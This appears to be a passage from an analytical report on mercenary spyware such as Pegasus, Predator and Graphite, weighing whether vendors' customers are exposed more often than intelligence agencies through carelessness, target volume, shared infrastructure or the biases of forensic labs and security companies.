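| 11 others who contacted SHARE | Apple notification | Targeted, infection not confirmed |
| Two others, including a student activist | NoviSpy on their phones | Infected by someone who had held the phone |
| Vladan Đokić, university rector | Pegasus traces | Infected, with high confidence |
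| Rade Bajić, prosecutor's office | Apple notification | Targeted, infection not confirmed |

If the rector's infection had its own row in the earlier table of zero-click attacks, it would add another vendor case.

Nobody has proved who operated Pegasus in these cases. The Serbian state is the obvious suspect, because NSO says it sells only to governments and the targets were domestic critics of the Serbian government. Amnesty International, in a statement quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, made a similar inference about the attack on the BIRN journalists, citing the Serbian-language domains and a consistent way of targeting civil society. *Two more Serbian opposition figures targeted with spyware, researchers say* (Smalley, 2026) treats the authorities' use of Pegasus as established, but the evidence is strong rather than conclusive, because it is circumstantial. *Serbian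 rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that the authorities have denied being behind earlier attacks.

It was much easier to identify the operator of NoviSpy. According to SHARE, when researchers first found it in 2024, it was sending stolen data to a server whose internet address belonged to Serbia's Security Information Agency. Someone had installed it on phones that police confiscated during interviews, so the victims also knew when their phones had been out of their hands. One of the 2026 infections came to light after a television station aired private Viber messages from the victim's phone. NoviSpy was new to investigators in 2024, which shows that they can find an unfamiliar tool if its operator is careless enough. An agency that infects phones remotely, uses anonymous servers and keeps the stolen messages to itself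 gives its victims far less reason to have their phones checked.

The 2023 attack on two members of Serbian civil society shows that spyware is easier to identify when investigators can study it in other cases. Apple warned the two targets on October 30, 2023, and Citizen Lab's *Spyware Targeting Against Serbian Civil Society* (2023) dated the attack to around August 16. Investigators could not name the spyware until late 2024, when Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* identified it as Pegasus, which they had kept studying since the attack. If the tool had belonged to an agency that used it on only a few people, they might never have seen another case that explained the traces.

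### From "state-sponsored" to "mercenary"

In October 2023, Apple warned two people that they might be targets of a "state-sponsored" attack. When it sent warnings to users in 92 countries on April 10, 2024, it instead called the threat a "mercenary spyware attack". Malwarebytes' *Apple warns people of mercenary attacks via threat notification system* (2024) notes that Apple changed the title of its support page to match.

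Reuters' *Apple drops term 'state-sponsored' attacks from its threat notification policy* brought the new wording to public attention and linked it to repeated pressure from the Indian government, as The Record's *Apple notifies users in 92 countries about mercenary spyware attacks* also reported. India was among the 92 countries whose users Apple notified, and a warning that blamed a state would have been awkward for its government. But the link is inferred from the order of events, and Apple may have had another reason to change the wording. It can sometimes tell that an attack involves a vendor's spyware without knowing which customer is using it, and "mercenary" describes what it knows then. Quartz called the new term a more ambiguous way of telling users that a foreign government was behind an attack.

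Apple has not said whether it would use the label "mercenary spyware attack" for an implant that an agency had built for itself, but it probably would. It says it warns users when it detects activity "consistent with" such an attack, by which it means an expensive, sophisticated attack on a very small number of people, and an agency's attack would fit that description. Apple also says that these attacks have historically been associated with state actors, "including" private companies that develop spyware for them, which does not exclude states that develop their own. Because Apple does not attribute the attacks to anyone, it does not need to work out whether the attacker bought the tool before it sends a warning. Apple might still word the warning differently if it recognised an agency's implant, but its support page does not mention another version.

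Readers of these notifications tend to take the label more literally. Citizen Lab tells recipients that a government probably targeted them with "Pegasus-style mercenary spyware", and Smalley writes that people widely regard the notifications as high-confidence indicators of commercial spyware. This reading is probably right in most cases, given how many confirmed cases involve vendors. But if an agency's target received a notification and posted it online, the press would very likely report another attack with commercial spyware, and only a forensic examination could correct the mistake. The notifications therefore cannot show what share of attacks comes from vendors' customers.

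## Are vendor customers careless, or do they simply target more people?

Vendors' customers may get caught more often than agencies because they are more careless, or they may be just as careful but attack far more people, so that a small risk per target adds up. The public evidence favours the second explanation, especially when several customers share one exploit. Customers do make mistakes, but many of the mistakes that exposed them were probably the vendors', and some behaviour that looks careless may reflect how little customers have to lose. If carelessness is the main cause, a careful operator could attack thousands of phones with little risk, but if volume is, even a careful operator has to keep the target list short.

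### How the risk grows with each target

Suppose a campaign has n targets, and each has the same small chance, p, of leading to its exposure. The chance that a given target does not expose the campaign is 1 − p. If the targets are independent of one another, the chance that none of them exposes it is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance of exposure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1%, a campaign with 20 targets has about a 2% chance of exposure, and a campaign with 1,400 has about a 75% chance. Nobody has measured p, so the table also gives results for a lower and a higher value.

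| Chance per target (p) | 20 targets | 90 targets | 1,400 targets | 10,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 13% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 75% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 60% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Carelessness can make exposure likely by raising the chance that any one target reveals the campaign, and so can targeting more people. With 1,400 targets, a 0.1% chance per target gives a 75% risk of exposure. With only 20 targets, the chance per target would have to be almost 7%, nearly 70 times as high, to produce the same risk. Vendors' customers could therefore be exposed much more often than agencies because they target more people, even if both took the same care with each phone.

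Targeting more people can explain why vendors' customers are exposed more often only if agencies attack fewer phones, and there is little public evidence on that. It seems likely, because an agency that has an exploit to itself has a good reason to save it for important targets. But Russia has claimed that Operation Triangulation hit thousands of phones. If that is true, at least one suspected agency operation was as large as a vendor's.

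Some targets are also much more likely than others to expose a campaign. A drug trafficker who suspects spyware will probably throw the phone away, while a journalist may take it to a forensic lab. One target with a 5% chance of exposing the campaign adds about as much risk as 50 targets with a 0.1% chance each. An operator that makes no technical mistakes can still run a high risk of exposure because of whom it targets.

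### What WhatsApp's lawsuit revealed about scale

The best public figures on volume come from WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO. The complaint covered attacks on more than 1,400 users in April and May 2019, according to *Landmark summary judgment decision for Meta and WhatsApp*, a summary by Davis Polk, the law firm that represented the two companies. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2025) reports in *Court document reveals locations of thousands of WhatsApp victims* that a later court document listed 1,223 users in 51 countries. Even at the lower figure, a 0.1% chance of exposure per target gives a 71% chance of exposure overall.

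Those two months were only part of NSO's use of WhatsApp. Davis Polk's *Trial victory for Meta and WhatsApp in spyware case* reports that NSO executives admitted at trial that the company had used the app to install spyware on the devices of up to tens of thousands of people, and had continued after WhatsApp sued. This account comes from the winning side's lawyers, and "up to" leaves the number vague, but it suggests that the campaign WhatsApp caught was a fraction of the total.

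If WhatsApp noticed the attack after about 1,400 targets, the simplest estimate of p is one in 1,400, or 0.07%. It would be lower if NSO's customers had reached thousands of other people first. An estimate from one campaign could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and we can study this campaign only because somebody discovered it. Still, an attacker who reaches more than a thousand people before anyone notices is not obviously careless.

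More than one government targeted these users. CTech's *Inside NSO's WhatsApp hack* describes NSO's customers using a single flaw against people in 51 countries. The number of customers is not public, but the filings show that NSO earned at least $31 million from its WhatsApp tools in 2019 and charged up to $6.8 million for a one-year licence, so it probably had at least five paying customers for them.

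Governments that share an exploit can all lose it if any one government's target exposes it. Citizen Lab's scans between 2016 and 2018 found 36 probable Pegasus customers. Suppose 36 governments use the same exploit, each has 20 targets, and each target has a 0.1% chance of exposing it. Each government's own targets create a 2% risk of losing the exploit, but the 720 targets together create a 51% risk for every government.

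The arrangement also gives each customer little reason to hold back. If one government doubles its list to 40 targets, the shared risk rises only from 51% to 52%. For an agency that has an exploit to itself, the risk would double, from 2% to 4%. The vendor's customer gets all the intelligence from its extra targets but passes most of the added risk to other governments.

If one government's mistake leads a messaging company to find an exploit, the targets of a cautious customer that used the same exploit may also receive warnings. But losing an exploit does not always expose the campaigns that relied on it.

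A vendor can reduce the risk its customers share by dropping some of them. TechNadu's *Over 1,200 WhatsApp Users Targeted by NSO Group's Pegasus Spyware* reports that NSO cut ties with ten governments accused of abuse, though any attacks that had drawn attention had already happened by then. Agencies sometimes share risk too. Charrier and colleagues think Chinese espionage groups have become better at sharing exploits with one another, so exclusive use of an exploit does not always distinguish agencies from vendors' customers.

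### Repeated attacks on the same phone

If an implant does not survive a restart, the attacker has to infect the phone again to regain access, so counting targets understates the number of attacks. Talos, the threat research arm of the networking company Cisco, thinks some vendors don't bother to make their implants survive restarts because they are so confident they can reuse the same zero-click exploit without being caught.

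Reinfection can make a short target list as risky as a long one. If 20 people restart their phones every week and the operator reinfects them each time, it carries out 1,040 infections in a year. If each infection had a 0.1% chance of being exposed, the chance of at least one exposure that year would be about 65%.

That figure is probably too high, because repeated attacks on one phone are not independent. If the owner never has the phone checked, the hundredth infection may be almost as safe for the attacker as the first. But each attempt passes through the messaging company's systems again and may crash a process or leave a new trace. An implant that survives restarts needs fewer reinfections, but it has to leave something on the phone for investigators to find. Reinfecting phones can therefore be a reasonable trade-off rather than a mistake.

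Someone deployed Pegasus against staff of the Salvadoran news outlet El Faro at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021, according to a count by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented the journalists in court (cited in Smalley, 2026, *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*). If each attempt carried a 0.1% risk of exposure, the risk of being exposed at least once would be about 20%. The attacks became more frequent in the days before El Faro published major investigations. This suggests that the operator accepted the risk to get fresh information at those moments, rather than repeating attacks out of carelessness.

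Investigators can't always tell repeated attacks from one long infection. Citizen Lab found traces of Graphite on the phone of Giuseppe Caccia, an Italian migrant-rescue activist, from seven dates between December 22, 2024 and January 31, 2025. The traces show that the spyware was running around those dates, but the operator may have infected the phone anywhere from one to seven times.

### One discovery leads to others

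The formula treats every target as a separate chance of discovery. In practice, whether anyone notices an attack often depends on a feature all the attacks share, such as whether the exploit sends messages that look unusual to WhatsApp.

If half of all exploits are invisible to investigators and the rest carry a 0.2% risk of exposure per target, the average risk is still 0.1%. A campaign with 20 targets still has about a 2% chance of exposure, but the chance for one with 1,400 targets falls from 75% to 47%, because extra targets add no risk when the exploit is invisible. Large campaigns are therefore less likely to be exposed than the simple formula suggests, though still much more likely than small ones. When investigators find a campaign, they tend to find many of its targets at once.

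A discovery can also raise the risk of exposure for later campaigns. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) describes evidence from Andrew Blaich, a security engineer at WhatsApp's owner, Meta. Blaich found 23 new WhatsApp accounts that matched patterns Meta had previously linked to NSO's testing. The patterns involved how the accounts were registered, which devices they used, and their connections to servers that Meta believed NSO controlled.

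In October 2026, the judge ruled that Meta had not proved NSO broke an order to stay off WhatsApp. Meta had withheld details of its methods, partly because publishing them would help spyware companies avoid detection, so the ruling leaves open whether NSO was behind the accounts Meta attributed to it. If Meta's attribution is right, a new NSO customer could be caught through patterns Meta learned from earlier attacks, even without being careless.

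### Who made the mistake?

A customer using a zero-click system has few chances to make a technical mistake. According to a WhatsApp filing quoted by The Record, NSO vice president Ramon Eshkar testified that the company obtained the WhatsApp accounts used for the attacks and controlled the servers that delivered the spyware. NSO disputes WhatsApp's description, but if it is accurate, NSO was responsible for any flaw in those accounts or servers that exposed the attacks.

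The customer chooses whom to attack and how often. Most of the other documented mistakes are the vendor's or hard to assign to either side.

| Mistake | Example | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking someone likely to investigate | A member of the European Parliament's spyware inquiry | Customer |
| Attacking a phone that another government had infected | Ayman Nour, an exiled Egyptian politician | Customers, perhaps unknowingly |
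| Using one account against several people | Two journalists attacked with Graphite | Customer or vendor |
| Using the same file names for different customers | Predator | Vendor |
| Showing a live customer system in a training video | Intellexa | Vendor |
| Giving servers recognisable names and certificates | Paragon | Probably the vendor |

Vendors' customers often attack people who already expect surveillance, such as the student activists in Serbia. Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek member of the European Parliament, was an even riskier target. Citizen Lab's *Espionage Against the European Parliament* (2026) found that someone infected his phone with Pegasus while he served on the committee investigating Pegasus.

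Yet this apparently reckless choice went unexposed for almost four years. Someone infected Kouloglou's phone in October 2022 and again in March 2023. Cyber Security News reports that Apple sent him three warnings, the first four days before the second infection, and that he does not recall seeing any. He contacted Citizen Lab in May 2026, and it published its findings that July. Even a target who knows a lot about spyware may be unlikely to expose an attack if he misses the warning.

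The first infection used PWNYOURHOME, a zero-click exploit that sent malicious data first to HomeKit, Apple's smart-home system, and then to iMessage. The phone looked up an email address tied to the HomeKit attack two minutes before a Pegasus process began using mobile data. The Hacker News reports that the same address appeared in attacks on Russian- and Belarusian-speaking journalists and activists living in Europe. Citizen Lab believes that each such address belonged to only one operator, so the reuse linked the cases. This mistake helped investigators connect attacks they already had evidence of, but it did not cause the first discovery.

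Two customers can also expose each other. In 2021, Citizen Lab reported that Ayman Nour's iPhone was infected with Pegasus and Predator at the same time, each operated by a different government. He had become suspicious because the phone was running hot. The two governments may not have known about each other, and an intelligence agency could be exposed the same way if it attacked someone whom others were also targeting.

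Intellexa shows how a vendor can expose both careful and careless customers. A leaked internal document from July 2020 called for giving each customer a separate encryption key, so that a breach at one would not endanger the rest. Intellexa's Predator spyware also had a component, Guard, that could delete the spyware if it detected signs of an investigation. But the document listed file names that matched Predator samples from a campaign against Egyptians. Amnesty International also found two programs with the same names running from the same unusual folder on infected phones in Egypt and Greece. Investigators could therefore recognise the spyware even if separate keys protected the customers' data.

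The leaked training video, which Intellexa made for its own support staff, also strengthened the evidence against one customer. It showed records of a failed attempt to infect a phone in Kazakhstan and two web addresses that imitated Kazakh news sites. Amnesty International had already linked those addresses to Predator and had named Kazakhstan as an Intellexa customer in 2023. The recording confirmed the link to Predator and led Amnesty to attribute the system in the video to Kazakhstan.

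### Paragon, the vendor that promised to be careful

Paragon, founded in Israel in 2019, presented itself as a more responsible alternative to NSO. One of its executives said it would sell only to governments that "abide by international norms and respect fundamental rights and freedoms". If badly chosen customers were the main reason for exposure, Paragon should have been harder to catch. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* explains how investigators caught it:

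1. In 2024, a collaborator told Citizen Lab about a web domain. The server behind it used unusual certificates, which are files that servers present to identify themselves.
2. Researchers searched the internet for certificates with the same features and found 150, about half of them in active use.
3. Two of the servers had also used a different type of certificate. This led to machines that seemed to be on the premises of Paragon and its customers, including some in Israel that had displayed a page titled "Paragon".
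4. Citizen Lab shared its findings with Meta. WhatsApp found and blocked a zero-click exploit, and on January 31, 2025 it warned about 90 people.
5. Citizen Lab examined the phones of three Italians who had received warnings and found traces of Graphite on two of them.

Paragon's exposure began with a server rather than a carelessly chosen target. The servers' shared design also points to the vendor, although Citizen Lab could not tell whether Paragon or its customers had rented them. Some code names on the customers' machines began with the same letter as the customer's country.

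Citizen Lab found suspected customers in Australia, Canada, Cyprus, Denmark, Israel and Singapore. Italy was not among them, although its government later admitted to being a customer. Citizen Lab thinks some customers had hidden their servers from internet scans. If Italy was one of them, hiding its servers did not prevent its exposure, because WhatsApp found the exploit and the Italian cases became the best known.

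The Paragon case counts against the idea that investigators only catch badly behaved or unskilled governments, because buying from a selective vendor did not protect Italy from the weaknesses of a shared system. It is an imperfect test of carelessness, though. Paragon's promise concerned whether customers would respect human rights, and a government can pass that check while having poor operational security, meaning the precautions that keep an operation hidden.

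The number of targets doesn't fully explain Paragon's exposure either. If each target carries a 0.1% risk of exposure, 90 targets give only a 9% chance. Citizen Lab believes the 90 were a fraction of Paragon's targets, which would make the risk higher. But the investigation began with a tip about a server, so the number of people attacked may have had little to do with the exposure. Sharing infrastructure among customers was probably a bigger problem for Paragon than the number of people any one customer targeted.

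Paragon's Graphite spyware loads itself into legitimate apps instead of running as its own program, so it leaves fewer obvious traces for forensic labs to find. But this precaution may have made Graphite easier for the companies that make those apps to detect, because they collect crash reports and other diagnostic data.

### What the Italian customers did

The Italian cases show customers' decisions more clearly. According to the Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists' phones were infiltrated with spyware*, the intelligence services' surveillance of Caccia's migrant-rescue group began under Prime Minister Giuseppe Conte and continued under the next two governments. Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, reports that the parliamentary committee overseeing the services found the surveillance lawful, though the activists dispute the justification.

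Surveillance that lasted through three governments looks like settled policy rather than one official's blunder. Still, these targets were risky choices. Luca Casarini, the other activist in the group whose phone had traces of Graphite, already had reason to expect surveillance, because Meta had warned him in February 2024 that a sophisticated hacker might be interested in his Facebook account. Citizen Lab thinks that warning probably concerned a different tool, but it could not identify who was using that tool.

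The journalists' cases are harder to explain. The committee concluded in June 2025 that Italy's intelligence services had not spied on Francesco Cancellato, the editor WhatsApp had warned, and it doubted that anyone had infected his phone. Prosecutors then commissioned a new examination of seven people's phones (Cronache della Campania, *Paragon case*, 2026). In March 2026, they confirmed that someone had hacked Cancellato's phone (Citizen Lab, *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware*, 2026). Their finding supersedes the earlier examination, which had not confirmed an infection.

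Blueprint for Free Speech's *Italian hacking scandal exposes the myth of 'ethical spyware'* adds that the prosecutors identified three attacks in the early hours of December 14, 2024, including the one on Cancellato, and thought they might belong to the same campaign. The prosecutors found no evidence linking the attack on Cancellato to Italy's domestic intelligence agency. If one operator attacked all three phones that night, the timing helped investigators connect the cases, as a reused account would.

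The target list also went beyond activists and journalists. IrpiMedia found that WhatsApp had warned Francesco Gaetano Caltagirone, one of Italy's richest businessmen. Nobody has published the full list, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 90 people were Italy's targets or how carefully the Italian agencies chose them.

Paragon had little power to check how its customers behaved. A vendor can vet a government before a sale, but it may struggle to supervise one that treats its targets as state secrets. Paragon offered to help Italy investigate Cancellato's case, but Italian officials declined, saying that giving the company access would damage their intelligence services' reputation with foreign partners. The parliamentary committee instead queried Paragon's databases itself. *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (Violante, 2026) reports that Paragon, for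 its part, had not answered requests from Italian magistrates.

Discoveries of spying on Italy's sea-rescue groups continued after earlier cases became public. Biselli (2026), in *Der Angriff auf uns ist Teil eines Angriffs auf die Demokratie*, reports that forensic experts found sophisticated spyware, apparently different from the tools in earlier cases, on the phone of Giorgia Linardi, a spokeswoman for the rescue organisation Sea-Watch. If the infection came after the Paragon scandal, the attacker targeted someone who had good reason to have her phone checked.

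### Have vendors become more careful?

Charrier and colleagues credit vendors with an "increased focus on operational security that likely hinders discovery". They also think attackers in general have become better at hiding browser exploits. They give no measurements for either judgement, but other evidence shows that vendors try to avoid discovery. In 2020, Intellexa planned for breaches and forensic investigations, and Paragon's newer systems use invented names such as "anxious-poet" instead of codes that hint at a country.

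If vendors are getting harder to catch, carelessness is a weaker explanation for their growing share of the zero-days that Google attributes. Researchers would be finding more of their exploits even though each attack was better hidden, which suggests that vendors' customers are carrying out more attacks. But Charrier and colleagues also report that researchers found more complete mobile exploit chains in 2025 than in the past, so the count may instead have risen because investigators improved faster than vendors did.

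Better vendor security also does little to change whom customers target. A customer can still put a self-deleting implant on the phone of a journalist who can contact a forensic lab, and Google's review does not address whether customers have become more selective.

### How little exposure costs

Apparent carelessness may be a reasonable response to weak penalties. Intellexa has faced US sanctions, repeated investigations and a criminal trial, but Google still described it as "thriving" in December 2025, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted* (2025). Google warned several hundred people at once that Intellexa's customers had targeted them since 2023. In summer 2025, a human rights lawyer in Pakistan received a Predator link, the first reported evidence of the spyware in that country.

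Intellexa has also kept finding exploits to use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified* reports that Google linked the company to at least 15 of the 70 zero-days Google's researchers had documented since 2021. This is weak evidence about the risk of zero-click attacks because Intellexa relies mainly on links that targets must click, but it shows that a vendor can survive repeated exposure.

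Courts have imposed some penalties on vendors and their executives. In February 2026, a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, including its founder, Tal Dilian, who has denied committing any crime. Rijtano reports that their sentences are suspended while they appeal. Kovacs (2025) reports in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* that the judge in WhatsApp's case against NSO cut the punitive damages from $167 million to $4 million. The reduced award is about an eighth of what NSO earned from its WhatsApp tools in 2019 alone. The judge also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, which could cost the company more than the damages. NSO has appealed.

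The governments that chose the targets have faced even fewer consequences. The Greek convictions did not identify who had ordered the surveillance. In Spain and Hungary, authorities have cited national security to withhold basic information from victims. A customer that expects to stay anonymous, or to have its actions declared lawful, can accept a risk per target that would be reckless for an operator with more to lose. It may then attack more people and take less care with each, so it is hard to tell whether carelessness or volume led to the exposure of the known cases.

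## How much of the skew comes from who examines phones and who publishes?

The public record depends on how attackers behave, whose phones investigators check, and what they choose to publish. Most exposed zero-click cases come from labs that help activists and journalists, whom vendors' customers often target, so the record is probably more skewed than the attacks themselves. But this can't be the whole explanation, because scans of business executives' phones have also found Pegasus. Western security companies add to the skew when they don't publish what they know about friendly governments' operations.

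### Whose phones get checked

Citizen Lab, Amnesty International and Access Now mainly help journalists, activists, opposition politicians and human rights workers, because that is their mission and few others will. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay point out in *A tale of two cybers* that civil society groups can rarely afford commercial protection, even though surveillance can lead to their members' detention or death. These victims also have a reason to let a lab publish its findings, since publicity may be their only way to put pressure on the government responsible.

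What a lab finds depends partly on what it sets out to study, so an investigation that starts with NSO will mostly find NSO's customers. In October 2018, Citizen Lab reported that NSO's Pegasus spyware had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada who was working with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. According to Maschmeyer and colleagues, Citizen Lab detected the infection only because it was already investigating human rights abuses that involved NSO's products.

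A diplomat, weapons engineer or AI researcher with a suspicious phone is more likely to take it to an employer's security team. If the team finds spyware, the employer has good reasons to keep quiet. A government may not want a rival to know that it has found the spyware, and a company has to consider liability. *New iOS Exploit "DarkSword" and a New Era of Mobile Security* (Shaheen, Shively et al., 2026) warns that one compromised phone can create significant legal exposure because of the messages, passwords and financial data on it. Kaspersky did publish what it found on its own employees' phones, but it sells security research, so publishing the discovery also helped advertise its business.

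Vendors' lead of 11 to one over suspected agencies in the earlier table of 13 zero-click cases owes a lot to the work of a single lab. Citizen Lab helped find ten of the cases, all involving vendors' spyware. Without those ten, the table would contain one vendor case (the WhatsApp attacks of 2019), one suspected agency operation (Triangulation) and one unexplained case. Three cases are far too few to estimate the true proportions, and the WhatsApp case alone covered about 1,400 people and several governments.

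Investigators' focus on activists distorts the comparison only if vendors' customers and agencies target different people. Suppose that investigators publicly confirm 5% of infections among activists but only 0.1% among officials, and that the two kinds of attacker infect the following numbers of people. All the figures are invented.

| Attacker | Activists infected | Officials infected | Cases made public |
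|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors' customers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 + 1 = 51 |
| Agencies | 100 | 1,000 | 5 + 1 = 6 |

In this example, vendors' customers carry out 65% of the infections but account for 89% of the published cases. If agencies also infected 1,000 activists, the published cases would split evenly, no matter how rarely anyone checked officials' phones. The example also assumes that investigators recognise an agency's implant as easily as a vendor's. They probably don't, which would make the published share even more misleading.

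Investigators for the Pegasus Project picked phones to examine from a leaked list of about 50,000 numbers. Amnesty International got positive results from 37 of 67 phones, or 55%. The rate was that high because the investigators were checking numbers they believed NSO's customers had already selected. Someone who interested only a top-tier agency would have had no reason to be on the list, so it cannot show how often those agencies attack phones.

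The 55% also does not apply to the whole list, where it would imply more than 27,000 successful or attempted infections. Amnesty International examined the phones behind about one in 750 of the numbers, and only where investigators could reach the owner and obtain the phone.

### Security companies have the opposite bias

Commercial security companies rarely discuss threats to civil society in their public reports, so those reports are a poor way to correct for the labs' focus on it. Maschmeyer and colleagues collected 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security companies and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the commercial reports, or 13%, discussed a threat to civil society. It was the main subject of 22, a secondary subject of 30, and mentioned only in passing in the other 30.

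Spyware vendors' products received even less attention. Eight of the 629 commercial reports tracked the products' use against particular targets, and two of those eight mentioned civil society. Yet Citizen Lab had detected spyware infrastructure in 12 countries in 2012 and in 51 by 2018.

According to the study, companies publish reports as advertising. A free report demonstrates the skills of a company that sells private intelligence and network protection, so the company favours new techniques, prominent victims and notorious attackers. The study quotes a researcher at one well-known company as saying that a public report needs "something unique", such as a zero-day. Activists make poor subjects for this advertising because they can't buy the product and attackers can often hack them with cheap methods.

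The companies may have ignored Pegasus because they saw little of it. They learn about attacks largely from their customers' computers and networks, and few Pegasus victims were customers. A lack of novelty doesn't explain why they ignored it, because Pegasus is expensive and unusual.

The companies and the research centres also blamed different governments for attacks on civil society:

| Government blamed | Campaigns in commercial reports | Campaigns in independent reports |
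|---|---|---|
| China, Russia or Iran | 35 | 6 |
| Any other government | 5 | 11 |

The 11 campaigns in the independent reports involved governments such as Ethiopia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, none of which appear in the commercial column. Neither column includes a campaign attributed to Israel or a member of the Five Eyes, so Western agencies are still missing when both kinds of publisher are counted.

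Maschmeyer and colleagues followed the coverage of three hacking groups to see whether companies were leaving civil society out of their reports on campaigns they knew about. Of the 57 commercial reports that discussed APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, only 15 mentioned civil society and only two made it a priority. Yet Citizen Lab had found that 21% of the targets in one APT28 phishing campaign belonged to civil society, nearly as many as the 24% in government.

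Five commercial reports discussed Tropic Trooper, a group with suspected links to China. None mentioned its attacks on Tibetan activists, even though one listed a domain containing "tibetnews" among the group's traces. The companies published nothing about another campaign against Tibetans, which Citizen Lab estimated had cost about $1,000, until the group behind it adopted more sophisticated methods.

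Ronald Deibert, who co-wrote the study, directs Citizen Lab, so he has an interest in showing that its work fills a gap. The study also concedes that independent reporting is biased towards civil society, and that the counts can't prove that commercial motives caused the pattern. But the imbalance in the commercial reports is too large for these reservations to matter much. A bigger limitation here is that the study's data end before any of the attacks in the zero-click table.

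The labs' bias and the companies' bias can both be real because the two groups mostly cover different devices. Companies report mainly on computers and networks, and on the Chinese, Russian and Iranian state hackers who attack them. Civil-society labs supply most of the public evidence about phones, which points mainly to vendors' customers. This difference in attackers is at least partly real, since Google's zero-day review covers both kinds of device and shows the same split.

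### Scans of phones outside civil society

iVerify offers a way to check phones whose owners have no connection to a civil-society lab. In May 2024 it released a $1 app that lets anyone scan a phone for signs of spyware. About 3,000 people used it, and the company confirmed seven Pegasus infections. After the press covered the results, people scanned another 18,000 devices, which produced 11 more detections in December 2024, as Frielingsdorf (2025), in *How Democratizing Threat Hunting is Changing Mobile Security*, reports.

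| Scans | Devices | Pegasus detections | Detections per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | About 3,000 | 7 | 2.3 |
| After the press coverage | About 18,000 | 11 | 0.6 |
| Both | About 21,000 | 18 | 0.9 |

Frielingsdorf, a co-founder of iVerify, gives the combined rate as about 1.5 per 1,000, but his counts work out at 0.9. The counts are also small, so chance matters. With seven detections, the first group's underlying rate could plausibly have been from about one to five per 1,000.

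These rates don't apply to phone owners in general, because the people scanned chose to take part, and many probably did so because they suspected something. iVerify said the first group came from the populations most likely to be targeted, including journalists, government officials and corporate executives. The rate fell sharply once publicity brought in a wider public. It appears to have kept falling, since the company's 2026 figures work out to roughly 0.27 mercenary spyware infections per 1,000 consumer scans.

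Help Net Security's *How widespread is mercenary spyware?* reports that five of the first seven detections dated from 2021 and 2022. A single scan can pick up an infection that is several years old, so the number of detections doesn't measure how often attacks happen in a given year.

The scans do show that Pegasus reaches well beyond civil society. Most of the victims in the second group were business executives, and the targets worked in government, finance, logistics and real estate. About half of the victims had received no notification from Apple. Civil-society labs would probably have missed most of these people, so the labs' focus hides vendor cases as well as agency cases. Wider checks might therefore find more of both, and would not necessarily narrow the gap between them.

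iVerify's scans are better at testing whether the vendors' lead comes from examining activists' phones than at detecting agencies' spyware. The scans included other kinds of phone owners, but the confirmed infections all involved known variants of Pegasus, and iVerify reported only the cases it could prove. An executive's phone could have carried an agency's unfamiliar implant without being counted. The company said it was still investigating several phones with traces of possible attacks, but it did not say who might have been responsible.

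### Silence about friendly governments

Even when investigators find an agency's operation, they may decide not to publish it. Several Western security companies have admitted doing this in some form. CyberScoop's *In the opaque world of government hacking, private firms grapple with allegiances* reports that FireEye, an American company, would not expose certain activities of "friendlies", such as a US-linked operation against suspected terrorists. A former CrowdStrike employee said that company, also American, had decided years earlier that being the first to write about US or allied operations was "not an advantageous thing to do", though it had no explicit rule.

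At least one company outside the United States has also withheld findings. Ronald Prins, the founder of the Dutch company Fox-IT, said it had not published details of malware called Regin because doing so might interfere with operations by the NSA and GCHQ, the American and British signals intelligence agencies.

Security companies can protect their customers from malware without telling the public about it. SecureWorks said it defended clients against suspected US government malware as it would against any other, but CyberScoop found no sign that it had published anything about a known US or allied group. McAfee added the technical traces from two of Kaspersky's reports on American operations to its antivirus software, but had never published such a report.

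Some companies also warn governments before they publish. A former US intelligence official told CyberScoop that such warnings had sometimes given the government more time to remove implants and take down servers. This could reduce exposure even when the company still publishes, because other investigators would have less to find. The official did not recall the government ever asking a company not to publish.

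American companies seem generally reluctant to name their own government. Romanosky and Boudreaux (2021), in *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Incidents*, write that US threat-intelligence companies avoid openly attributing operations to it. They cite a tracker from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that listed only 22 incidents sponsored at least partly by the United States, and say the small number has several possible explanations.

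Companies sometimes don't know whose operation they have found, so they can expose one they might otherwise have kept quiet about. The Finnish company F-Secure found one piece of Regin because it conflicted with a Microsoft update on a customer's server, and no one connected it to a larger spying platform until many months later. FireEye once described an exploit that researchers later tied to a group now commonly linked to the CIA.

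### Why rivals find each other's tools

If Western companies stay silent, companies in rival countries have the motive and the opportunity to speak up. *Infosec industry splits into political lines in the hunt for spies* (iTnews, about 2015) explains that Kaspersky found American operations partly because it sold antivirus software in Russia and Iran, where American spies were active. Much of its research used data from customers' computers. CrowdStrike was less likely to encounter the most ambitious American operations because it refused to sell in Russia or China, to avoid pressure to hide those governments' activities. So even a company with no political loyalties will tend to find the spies who attack its customers.

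Loyalties may also matter. Current and former Kaspersky employees told reporters that the company had hesitated to publish its findings on at least two suspected Russian operations. In one case it sent a private report to paying customers but did not publish more widely until five months after the British company BAE Systems had exposed the campaign. Eugene Kaspersky, its chief executive, said the company was simply late. It eventually published both findings.

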